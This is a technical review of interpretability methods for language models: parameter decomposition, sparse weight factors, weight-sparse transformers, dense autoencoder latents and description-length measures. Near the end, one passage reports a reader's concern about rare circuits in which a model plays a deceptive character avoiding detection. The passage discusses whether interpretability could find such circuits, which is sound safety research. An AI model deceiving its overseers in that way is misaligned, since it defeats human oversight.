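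The 150 parts do not fully explain the model's prediction. By themselves they give "her" a probability of 1.000, compared with 0.586 in the full model, because the search rewarded a high probability rather than a match with the model. Under adversarial removal, the probability is 0.443. The researchers traced only the strongest routes and did not try to interpret all 150 parts.

### Attention to recent tokens

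Attribution graphs made with CLTs take attention patterns as given. VPD splits the matrices that produce these patterns. For a head comparing token q with an earlier token k, the attention score is, apart from the small contribution of Δ,

score = Σᵢⱼ (vᵢ · x_q)(vⱼ · x_k)(uᵢᵀ R uⱼ)

where i runs over the query subcomponents and j over the key subcomponents. The vectors uᵢ and uⱼ are the parts of their write vectors that belong to this head, and R is a fixed rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Layer 1 has only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, so each head's score has at most 720 such terms.

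Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token, and in this model it is one of the six heads in layer 1. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this behaviour depends on one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which the model needs on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In several heads, the last factor in this pair's attention term is largest when the tokens are close together. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

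A single mechanism therefore spans several heads, and studying the heads one at a time would have revealed only pieces of it. The reason for this spread is less clear. Each head may copy different information from the previous token, but the evidence for this is weak because the overlap between what the heads read was close to that expected of random matrices.

Parts that the model needs on almost every token also expose a limit of the method. If two subcomponents of one matrix always have an importance of 1, their masks never change, and only their sum affects the output. The sum can be divided in other ways, for example

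u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = u₁(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + (u₂ − u₁)v₂ᵀ

and nothing in the reconstruction losses favours the true division. In a forum reply, Bushnaq and colleagues concede that VPD would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all used at every position. They expect the problem to become much more manageable once the circuits are idle some of the time, unless they are always idle together. The limit would matter most if the computations of greatest interest turned out to be general ones that the model uses constantly.

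### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent's label is accurate, changing the subcomponent should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. They then tried to change one of them so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o".

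They kept the subcomponent's read direction v, which detects the emoticon, and replaced its write direction u with

−α · u_o / ‖u_o‖

where u_o is the direction that makes the token "o" more likely and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because v · x is negative on emoticons, so the two signs cancel. The edit raised the probability of "o" after the start of an emoticon and left most other predictions nearly unchanged.

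For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix to do the same job. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents. The edit is good evidence that this one part does what they thought, but it provides little evidence about the other 9,971.

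*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same model and decomposition to try a method between manual editing and ordinary fine-tuning. Its author trained selected subcomponents, and performance improved immediately after the switch to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This single exploratory case is another small sign that the labels can guide changes to the model.

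### Interactions at the nonlinearities

The arrows in VPD's attribution graphs have the same limitation as other gradient-based measures. The strength of the arrow from subcomponent s to subcomponent t is

(∂aₜ/∂aₛ) · aₛ · gₛ

where a is how strongly the input matches a subcomponent's read direction, and the derivative counts only the direct effect of s on t. This is a straight-line estimate that holds near one particular input. It can badly underestimate an influence that passes through an attention head already attending almost entirely to one token, because a small change then has almost no effect on the head while removing s might have a large one.

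The straight line is nearly exact for many connections. The query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of each MLP take their input directly from the residual stream, so their inputs are sums of earlier subcomponents' outputs, apart from a rescaling step. The interactions that Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet explained affect the second matrix of each MLP and the attention output matrices, whose inputs come from neurons and attention patterns.

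They give one reason to hope that the combinations are simple. If a model looks up the location of the Eiffel Tower and adds months of the year in the same MLP, training should discourage the two circuits from interfering with each other. To check, they estimated how much each pair of subcomponents c and c′ in the first matrix of an MLP could interact:

I(c, c′) = [Σₙ |uₙ| |u′ₙ| / Σₙ uₙ²] · [Σₜ |hₜ| |h′ₜ| / Σₜ hₜ²]

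The first factor is large when both subcomponents write strongly to the same neurons n. The second is large when both are active and needed on the same tokens t. Here h is a subcomponent's activation times its causal importance. A subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1.

In layer 0, many of the large values were between subcomponents that a separate clustering step had already grouped together, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. But Bushnaq and colleagues stress that the measure is crude, and it does not show how much any of these interactions changes the model's output.

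## Sparse factors of pretrained weight matrices

VPD relies on a large second network to predict which parts matter on each token. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, get their parts from the weights without training another network. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices with many zeros:

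W ≈ AB

For an incoming activation row vector h, the original matrix outputs hW and the replacement outputs hAB. Column i of A and row i of B form "bottleneck unit" i. Each unit is a rank-one piece, like a subcomponent in VPD, but it depends on only some entries of h and affects only some entries of the output. Each nonzero entry of A or B is one connection, or edge.

SWD aims for fewer connections rather than fewer active units. It has no mechanism for switching units off, so practically every unit is active on every token, and SWD offers no simplification as measured by L0.

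### Finding the factors

SWD chooses A and B to minimise

E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

where the average is over activations from a sample of calibration text. The sparsity s is 1 − K/N, where N is the number of nonzero weights in W, so at s = 0.5 the factors have half as many nonzero entries as W. The same error can be written as

tr[(W − AB)ᵀ G (W − AB)], where G = E[hᵀh]

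The matrix G gives more weight to errors in directions where the activations are large. The zero-data variant replaces G with the identity matrix, so it needs no text and minimises the sum of squared differences between the entries of W and AB.

Suppose W connects four inputs to four outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
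| Input 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

One unit can sum inputs 1 to 3 and write three times the total to each of outputs 1 to 3, using six edges. Another can carry input 4 to output 4 with two edges. Together they reproduce the ten nonzero weights exactly with eight edges.

With only six edges, SWD has to leave something out. It could keep only the first unit, or it could keep the second and use the other four edges to connect two of the first three inputs to two of the first three outputs. In this example, the inputs are independent and average zero, with a mean square of 0.1 for inputs 1 to 3 and 10 for input 4.

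| What the six edges cover | Squared error in the weights | Mean squared error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| All nine 3s | 16 | 160 |
| The 4 and four of the 3s | 45 | 4.5 |

The zero-data variant would select the first option and the calibrated version the second. The same trade-off appeared when Yan and colleagues factored a matrix from GPT-2 small at s = 0.75. The zero-data product was closer to W, with a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415, but the calibrated product increased the loss less. Even the closer product had a squared error equal to 13% of W's squared size (0.366² ≈ 0.13), and SWD has no Δ-component to make up the difference.

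Finding the best factors is computationally intractable, so SWD uses a heuristic that Boza and Macko developed for compressing models. It holds one factor fixed while improving the other, then does the reverse. Each improvement solves a least-squares problem, keeps as many of the largest entries as the budget allows, and carries the resulting discrepancy into the next solution. After 40 rounds for GPT-2, or 8 for the larger models, SWD freezes the positions of the nonzero entries and refits the values in one factor. The result is not unique, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the units can depend on the calibration text, the starting point and the budget.

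### One matrix at a time

The main experiments replaced the second matrix of one MLP in each of GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. The SWD rows below use s = 0.5.

| Model | Replacement | Tokens used to fit it | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | SWD | 16,384 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small | Transcoder, 3,072 latents | 2.05 million | 0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SWD | 2,048 | 0.0007 |
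| Qwen2.5-3B | Transcoder, 12,288 latents | 25.2 million | 0.0012 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SWD | 2,048 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Transcoder, 24,576 latents | 134 million | 0.0004 |

SWD used less than 1% of the transcoders' data in every case. But these differences in loss are tiny, and the negative one suggests that replacing a single matrix in so large a model barely affects the loss. The test also suits SWD better than transcoders, which normally replace a whole MLP. A single matrix is a linear map, and SWD approximates it with another linear map, while a transcoder has to approximate it with latents that clip negative values.

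Yan and colleagues then looked for the units behind four behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun for a name or completing a date range with a later year. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right answer. They left the top few unchanged, held the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the preference remained. They also did the reverse, holding only the top units at their averages.

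With loss increases matched to within 0.001, SWD reached the same scores with substantially fewer edges than transcoders on all four tasks. It also beat a variant of VPD trained to reproduce the matrix's output. (The original VPD objective never came close enough in loss for a comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens.)

On the date task, SWD needed 12,303 edges and a transcoder needed 184,320. This was a separate test in which removed units were set to zero, and it used the SWD version with s = 0.75. That version's loss increase was 0.0083, about 16 times the transcoder's, so the two were not equally faithful. Each transcoder latent here has 3,840 edges, so the transcoder used 48 latents. An average SWD unit at this sparsity has 768 edges, so SWD probably used about 16 units. Most of the 15-fold difference would then come from SWD having fewer edges per unit.

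Yan and colleagues tested whether factoring alone produces small circuits by splitting the same matrix exactly into units with no zeros, once by singular value decomposition and once with random directions. These versions needed more edges than SWD. When the researchers counted units instead of edges, these versions were competitive with SWD on one task and, at low thresholds, on another. So the zeros account for much of the saving in edges, but 768 edges per unit is still far too many for a person to read one by one.

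Because the rest of the model is intact, a high score with few units can also mean that the matrix matters little for the task. On a task about completing code documentation, three units from the zero-data variant kept 96% of the preference for the right answer. The other 765 units may affect that behaviour only through their average values, or the behaviour may depend mostly on other layers.

The results were more mixed when Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2 small. SWD often needed fewer edges, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of unit counts and of how much behaviour the kept units preserved. As in VPD, the units can also interact at the original nonlinearity. The researchers measured this by comparing the effect of removing two units at once with the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Among 8,128 pairs of high-energy units, the median interaction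 was about 9% of the size of the units' own effects, and the largest was 22%. A full explanation would have to account for a great many of these modest interactions.

Some evidence suggests that the units are meaningful. Of six highly ranked units in the date task, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. But the sample was only 2,048 tokens, and many of the published excerpts are about lobsters, so a larger sample might lead to different labels.

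### Replacing all the matrices

Small errors matter more when they accumulate across many replaced matrices. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with factors that had 26.8 million nonzero entries in total, about 32% as many as the original matrices. The resulting model had a loss of 3.90. They then trained the nonzero values to predict text, keeping every zero in place, and the loss fell to 3.44. They show the original model's loss only as a line on a graph, so the exact increase in loss can't be calculated for either result.

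It is doubtful that the fine-tuned factors still describe GPT-2. They were originally fitted to reproduce each matrix's output, but fine-tuning rewarded correct predictions however the model reached them. Fine-tuning a model around an SAE raises the same problem. Some of the improvement may also come from adapting to the training text, a collection that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. The original model would probably have improved too with the same fine-tuning.

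The fine-tuning settings allow each value in the factors to change by no more than about 0.0006 over all 2,000 steps, so the product of the factors may be nearly as close to the original weights as it was before fine-tuning. Yet these small changes, spread over millions of values, lowered the loss by 0.46, so closeness in the weights does not guarantee the same computation. A better test would be to measure the KL divergence from the original GPT-2, ideally with a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same text for comparison. Without that evidence, the version with a loss of 3.90 is the safer description of the original, and the fine-tuned version is better treated as a related model.

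### Training with sparse weights from the start

Yan and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch to have about the same number of nonzero weights. The model trained from scratch reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.88 billion tokens, while SWD used 20.6 million. But SWD's total excludes the text used to pretrain GPT-2, and the model trained from scratch was only 58% of the way through its planned training.

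Training a sparse model from scratch removes the reconstruction gap, because the sparse model is itself the model under study. However, researchers then learn about a different model from the one they may have wanted to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

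The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, and searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do each one. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

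The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The four main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network.

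Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a small circuit alone. However, the shared error does not prove that the ordinary models use the same mechanism.

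*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the same project, says that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions without interference. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Chips process dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones, and Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never catch up. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Some concepts remained spread over several nodes, and the researchers accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

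### Whether the small circuits are real

A search for a small circuit can find one that the model does not use. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes an attempt to replicate the work on three English-language tasks. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the same search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 nodes for the genuine pronoun task.

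In another test, the original model preferred the correct pronoun whether the two people in a sentence had different genders or the same gender. The author searched for circuits using only the different-gender sentences. Many of the resulting circuits got the same-gender sentences almost completely wrong, so they could not be what the model was using. Some nodes also responded to different things once the rest of the network was removed.

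The post's author usually set removed nodes to zero. Gao and colleagues instead held them at their averages, and this gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The post's criticism therefore applies more to the search for circuits than to sparse training itself. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition attributes the problem to cancellation between parts, which is also why VPD uses random and adversarial removals, and recommends such removals here too. SWD's circuits may be less vulnerable because Yan and colleagues rank units once instead of optimising the selection, but they also remove all the other units together.

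*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from the weights rather than searching for a circuit that fits a chosen task. It examines what each weight does on its own, including weights that belong to no known circuit. This approach could eventually give a more complete account of a sparse model.

### Bridges to ordinary models

To connect their sparse models to existing dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP step. An encoder fᵢ turns the dense model's activations at step i into sparse-model activations, and a linear decoder gᵢ turns them back. Besides ordinary next-token loss, training penalises errors in both translations and the differences

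KL(dense model, dense up to step i and sparse afterwards)

KL(dense model, sparse up to step i and dense afterwards)

summed over all steps. With L steps there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, but training covers only mixtures that switch once.

The researchers tested the bridges on two tasks using four-layer models. In the first, they changed a sparse-model channel that recorded the type of quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply on a prompt that required a double one. In the second, they tried to make the dense model treat a line beginning with "return" as if it began with "while". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

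Both results show that a channel in the sparse model can be used to find a direction with the expected effect in the dense model, but not that the dense model computes that information through the same few connections. Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand and call the results preliminary. They also note that each bridge amounts to an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual-stream activations. Using a sparse model to explain a dense one therefore brings back the reconstruction error that training from scratch avoids.

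## Latents that are active on most tokens

SAEs, transcoders and VPD all assume that a model uses only a few of its parts on any one token. Yet SAEs regularly contain dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, often between 10 and 50%. These are hard to label because researchers usually look for what the passages that activate a latent have in common. When a latent is active on 40% of tokens, those passages look much like a random sample of text. If much of a model's computation is dense, methods that assume sparsity will describe it badly, which may account for some of the residue.

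*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens. Its figures imply that an SAE with about 16,000 latents on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B has roughly 105 dense ones. These make up 0.6% of the dictionary, but on average at least 10 of them are active on each token.

### From artefact to feature

Early on, researchers attributed these latents to the way SAEs are trained. JumpReLU SAEs are trained with the same penalty for every active latent, however strongly it activates, whereas an L1 penalty grows with the strength of the activation. In a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped develop these SAEs, guessed that switching to an L1 penalty would resolve the problem of high-frequency latents, though nobody had checked. Gao and colleagues noticed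 that some of their most frequently active latents had a partner pointing in the opposite direction. They suspected an optimisation failure in which the partner cancels activations the first latent should not have had.

*Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025) describes a modified sparsity penalty meant to remove latents that are active on most tokens. A commenter on the relevant section, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, objected that these latents might be directions within a dense subspace that the model uses. A penalty that split them into latents that activate less often could then raise interpretability scores while making the SAE less faithful to the model.

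Sun, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from training or from the activations. They identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, meaning all the vectors those latents can produce in combination. They then removed that subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, and an SAE trained on those activations still developed dense ones. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result. Longer training did not remove dense latents either, and their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

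If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have formed from the remaining activations. An alternative explanation is that dense latents form along any high-variance direction. The control may not rule this out, because it matched the number of latents but probably removed much less variance. Still, variance seems unlikely to explain most dense latents, since only one pair closely followed the direction of greatest variance and the others did not lie mainly in the top five.

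### Two latents for one line

Most very dense latents belong to an antipodal pair, two latents with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is the direction a latent reads and d the direction it writes. If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. (Two near-copies would also score highly, but the researchers found none.) The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

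Pairs of opposite latents are useful because a latent's activation cannot be negative. Suppose the model stores a number a along one direction, and a is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. A single latent can represent a only if the SAE's constant vector is at the bottom of the range, so that the activation is a + 1, which averages 1. With two opposite latents, one is active when a is positive and the other when a is negative. Their combined activation is |a|, which averages 0.5, so the pair halves the L1 penalty. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) likewise explains dense antipodal pairs as a consequence of the dictionary-learning objective, using a solvable case in which all the data lie along one line.

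The model therefore represents a single line, which the SAE splits into two latents. This also explains why individual dense latents are often active on up to half of all tokens even when the quantity behind them is always present. It fits the evidence better than cancellation does, because two latents can cancel each other only when both are active. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that most high-frequency latents never activate on the same token as their partner. However, Gao and colleagues were studying different SAEs, so some of their pairs may have cancelled each other, as they suspected.

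The workshop paper also found that SAEs trained from different random starting points agreed on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents within it. A small example shows why. Suppose an activation is pu + qw, where u and w are perpendicular directions of length 1, and p and q are two unrelated quantities. The same vector is

[(p + q)/√2] · [(u + w)/√2] + [(p − q)/√2] · [(u − w)/√2]

so an SAE could use the rotated directions instead and reconstruct it just as well. If p and q are sparse, so that usually only one of them is nonzero, the rotated version needs two active parts where the original needs one, and a sparsity penalty favours the original. If both are nearly always nonzero, each version needs two parts, and sparsity gives little reason to prefer the true directions.

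### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each class.

| Class | What it represents | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with the distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Context binding | Which of a text's main ideas is current | More than 75% of changes caused by steering go the expected way |
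| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate confidence | More than 20% of the read direction lies in 10 such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
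| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Position latents are the easiest to understand. A model always needs information about roughly how far it is into a sentence, for example to predict a full stop, so it makes sense to store this on every token. One paragraph latent did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted, which suggests it tracks real paragraphs rather than formatting. Gao and colleagues had found similar latents in GPT-2 small. In every SAE they examined, the two densest latents were one that was more active later in the text (active on about 40% of tokens) and one that was more active earlier (about 35%).

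The meaning of the context-binding latents seems to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair at layer 12 appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model towards each latent in turn and asked another language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that did best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, which hold whatever idea is current, but they cannot rule out that each direction has one fixed meaning too abstract to recognise. If the directions do work like registers, a short description of each would still exist, though it could not be a fixed topic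 label.

Nullspace latents affect predictions indirectly. Before a language model converts its final vector into next-token scores, it rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3, and a perpendicular part that barely affects them has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the perpendicular part, the first part would have length 1 after rescaling, so the scores would be further apart and the model more confident.

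Removing one nullspace pair at layer 25 lowered the entropy of Gemma's predictions, meaning they became more concentrated on a few tokens. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the rescaling factor, which supports the explanation. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their purpose is unknown.

The alphabet latents become dense only in the last layer. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. The same SAE also had sparse latents for special cases, such as one for "br" that was active on 0.6% of tokens.

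Sun and colleagues say they have explained less than half of the dense latents. The share probably varies by layer, since nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25 and alphabet latents another 20%. Assigning a latent to a class may also explain little about it. A latent could pass the position test with a rank correlation of 0.4, which accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks, and mostly track something else. Many position latents, however, were clearly separated from the rest. The principal-component class describes a latent's geometry but not its meaning. The researchers also suspect some of the unexplained latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their classification covers one model, with one dictionary size per layer.

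The dense subspace is fairly stable from layer to layer. It changes little within layers 0 to 4 or within layers 10 to 22, then changes sharply near the output. Random sets of non-dense latents showed almost no overlap between layers. Explaining the dense directions in one middle layer might therefore explain much of the dense subspace in a dozen others.

### Density from too many active latents

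Some dense latents come from the SAE's settings. With k of n latents active per token, the average latent is active on k/n of all tokens. With 2,048 latents and k = 512, that is 25%, so the average latent would count as dense by Sun and colleagues' definition regardless of what the model computes.

Gao and colleagues looked for this problem in SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. As k approaches 768, an SAE can do well by learning the directions with the most variance and using most of them on every token. To detect such solutions, they measured the average density of each SAE's 768 densest latents. This density began to rise around k = 256 and was high at k = 512. There, the reconstruction error also stopped following the earlier trends and depended much less on dictionary size.

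They also tested whether each latent had a narrow effect on the model's output. They deleted latents one at a time and recorded the changes δ in the scores of all possible tokens, at that position and later ones. The share of scores affected was

(Σ|δ|)² / (N · Σδ²)

where N is the number of scores. If m scores change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, this equals m/N. For SAE latents the share was 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream and about 64% expected for random changes. Raising k at first made the effects narrower, but at k = 512 they became broader again, and the latents looked noticeably less interpretable.

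On one automated measure, however, the SAE with n = 2,048 and k = 512 did unusually well. The measure used short token patterns to predict when a latent is active, and a pattern that matches almost everything is a good predictor of a latent that is almost always active. Gao and colleagues recognised this as a flaw in the measure, which checked only whether a latent was active, not how strongly. A high explanation score for a dense latent is therefore not good evidence that the latent is understood.

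These SAEs are weak evidence of how dense the model itself is. The density appeared because the researchers allowed more latents to be active. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the density disappeared when they removed a particular part of the activations.

### Weights that almost every token needs

Decomposing weights also produces dense parts. In VPD, attention to recent tokens depends on a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that the model needs on nearly every token. Bushnaq and colleagues report that these two have the largest weights of any query or key subcomponent in layer 1, and that the vast majority of the layer's attention scores seem to involve at least one of them. They make up only about two of the 19 subcomponents that the average token needs in that layer, so L0 greatly understates how much of the layer's behaviour they influence.

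A part that is always active can contribute to a computation that happens only some of the time. The same query subcomponent interacts with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words, and which the model needs on 16% of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that differ from head to head. Because the query subcomponent is always active, the key subcomponent in effect determines which earlier tokens receive this attention.

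Unlike the usual measure of SAE density, VPD also distinguishes between a part being active and being needed. Another query subcomponent in layer 1 responds strongly to most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs. The model typically needs it only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb, because a matching key affects attention only in that case. Some SAE latents that look dense may likewise be active on many tokens where later layers don't use them.

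### Whether dense means irreducible

Sparse methods look for short descriptions, but a description can also be short because it has few dimensions, so dense structure can have one too. A direction that tracks distance from the start of a sentence takes one vector to specify and adds one number per token, and its meaning fits in a phrase. The attention to recent tokens in VPD is just as easy to state. The density of some parts is therefore not enough to support the pessimistic reading of the residue.

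A dense subspace with many dimensions is a harder case. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses activations of the form

h = a · v₁ + b · g

where v₁ is one stable direction and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions (here k is the number of dimensions). Each coordinate of g has a variance of 1/(k − 1), so the total squared length of g averages 1 whatever k is. Suppose a = b = 1 and k = 101. The coordinate along v₁ is 1, while the other hundred are typically around 0.1. An SAE that ignores values below 0.5 keeps v₁ and drops practically everything else, which is half of the squared length on average.

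Variation of this kind would end up mostly in the residue instead of forming dense latents. The dense latents researchers see are probably the easier part of a model's dense structure, since each pair covers a line strong enough to justify a latent that is active on most tokens. Even if researchers explained all of them, they still wouldn't know how much many-dimensional dense structure the SAE had missed. Engels and colleagues put this sort of structure in the dense component of the error. But the calculation assumes that the variation is random. In a real model it could be a simple function of something nobody has thought to measure, and it would then have a short description even though no sparse dictionary could express it.

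Naming the directions in a dense subspace is difficult even when an SAE captures it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Dorrell derives a related condition for SAEs with an L1 penalty. If two features are never inactive at the same time and their directions are similar, the true pair is not a stable solution, because the SAE can merge them with little downside. The dense latents that an SAE finds may therefore be combinations of the model's own features. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their latents for sentence and paragraph position were hard to tell apart. Researchers can test directly whether a subspace contains position, but only if they already suspect that it does.

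A model can have dense structure even if its SAE has no dense latents. Dorrell shows that, in the limit of a very large dictionary, the best solution assigns a latent to each ray, meaning each direction outward from the SAE's constant vector in which data points lie. Suppose a model always stores some angle as a point on a circle. Four latents, arranged in two antipodal pairs, can represent the angle, with each active half the time. A larger dictionary could use 360 latents, one for each degree, with each active on about 0.3% of tokens. This dictionary looks sparse, but it is 90 times as large and the model's computation is the same. A single line has only two rays, so a larger dictionary cannot divide it further in this way. This is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that the latents along the direction of greatest variance persisted across dictionary sizes.

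In the forum discussion of VPD, one reader argued that the method relies on each part mattering on only a few tokens, whereas the circuits most important to interpret are probably useful on many. The reader's examples were a model playing a deceptive character that tries not to get caught, and a model steering a story towards a chosen ending. Such circuits might be active on about one token in 10,000 of the text used for initial training, but much more often after later training if they were driving dangerous deception. The reader doubted that transformers are very sparse, but would not have been surprised if small ones had a complete, sparse explanation that people could understand.

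As noted earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD has trouble mainly with circuits that are always used together. If so, a circuit used on one token in 10,000, or even on a third of all tokens, should cause no special difficulty. If a circuit is always active in one setting, researchers might still separate it by also training the decomposition on text where it is inactive. That would not help with circuits that a model uses together on every kind of text, and nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour depends on such circuits.

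## Description length as a test of progress

A decomposition can nearly always explain more by using more parts, so a smaller residue is progress only if the explanation has not grown to match. The extreme case is a complete record of the network's computation on an input, which leaves no residue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" of the output. It exists for every network and amounts to a formal proof that the input gives the output. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) checks it against a list of explanatory virtues and finds it causal, falsifiable and about the model's real internals. It is still a poor explanation, because even for a small language model it lists tens of millions of multiplications per token.

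The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both sides of this trade-off in bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the usual two-part form:

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has M. The best model has the smallest total. For a decomposition, the total has three terms:

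dictionary + parts active on each token + remaining error

The dictionary is a one-time cost, while the other two recur on every token.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the active latents for each token, and the friend uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector to within an agreed error. If the dictionary has D latents and L0 of them are active, the message for one token takes at most about

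L0 · (B + log₂ D) bits

B is the number of bits for each latent's activation, and log₂ D is the number needed to identify the latent. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents to reach the same error, but each takes more bits to identify. The shortest message therefore tends to come from a dictionary of intermediate size, as in this comparison for GPT-2 small with B = 7.

| Code | Active parts | Dictionary size | Published bits per token |
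|---|---|---|---|
| Public SAE, layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation vector | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure appears to be a mistake. Identifying one of 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits, and the formula adds 7 to give 2,006, but the published figure is 7 times 1,999. With the corrected total, the SAE still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin.

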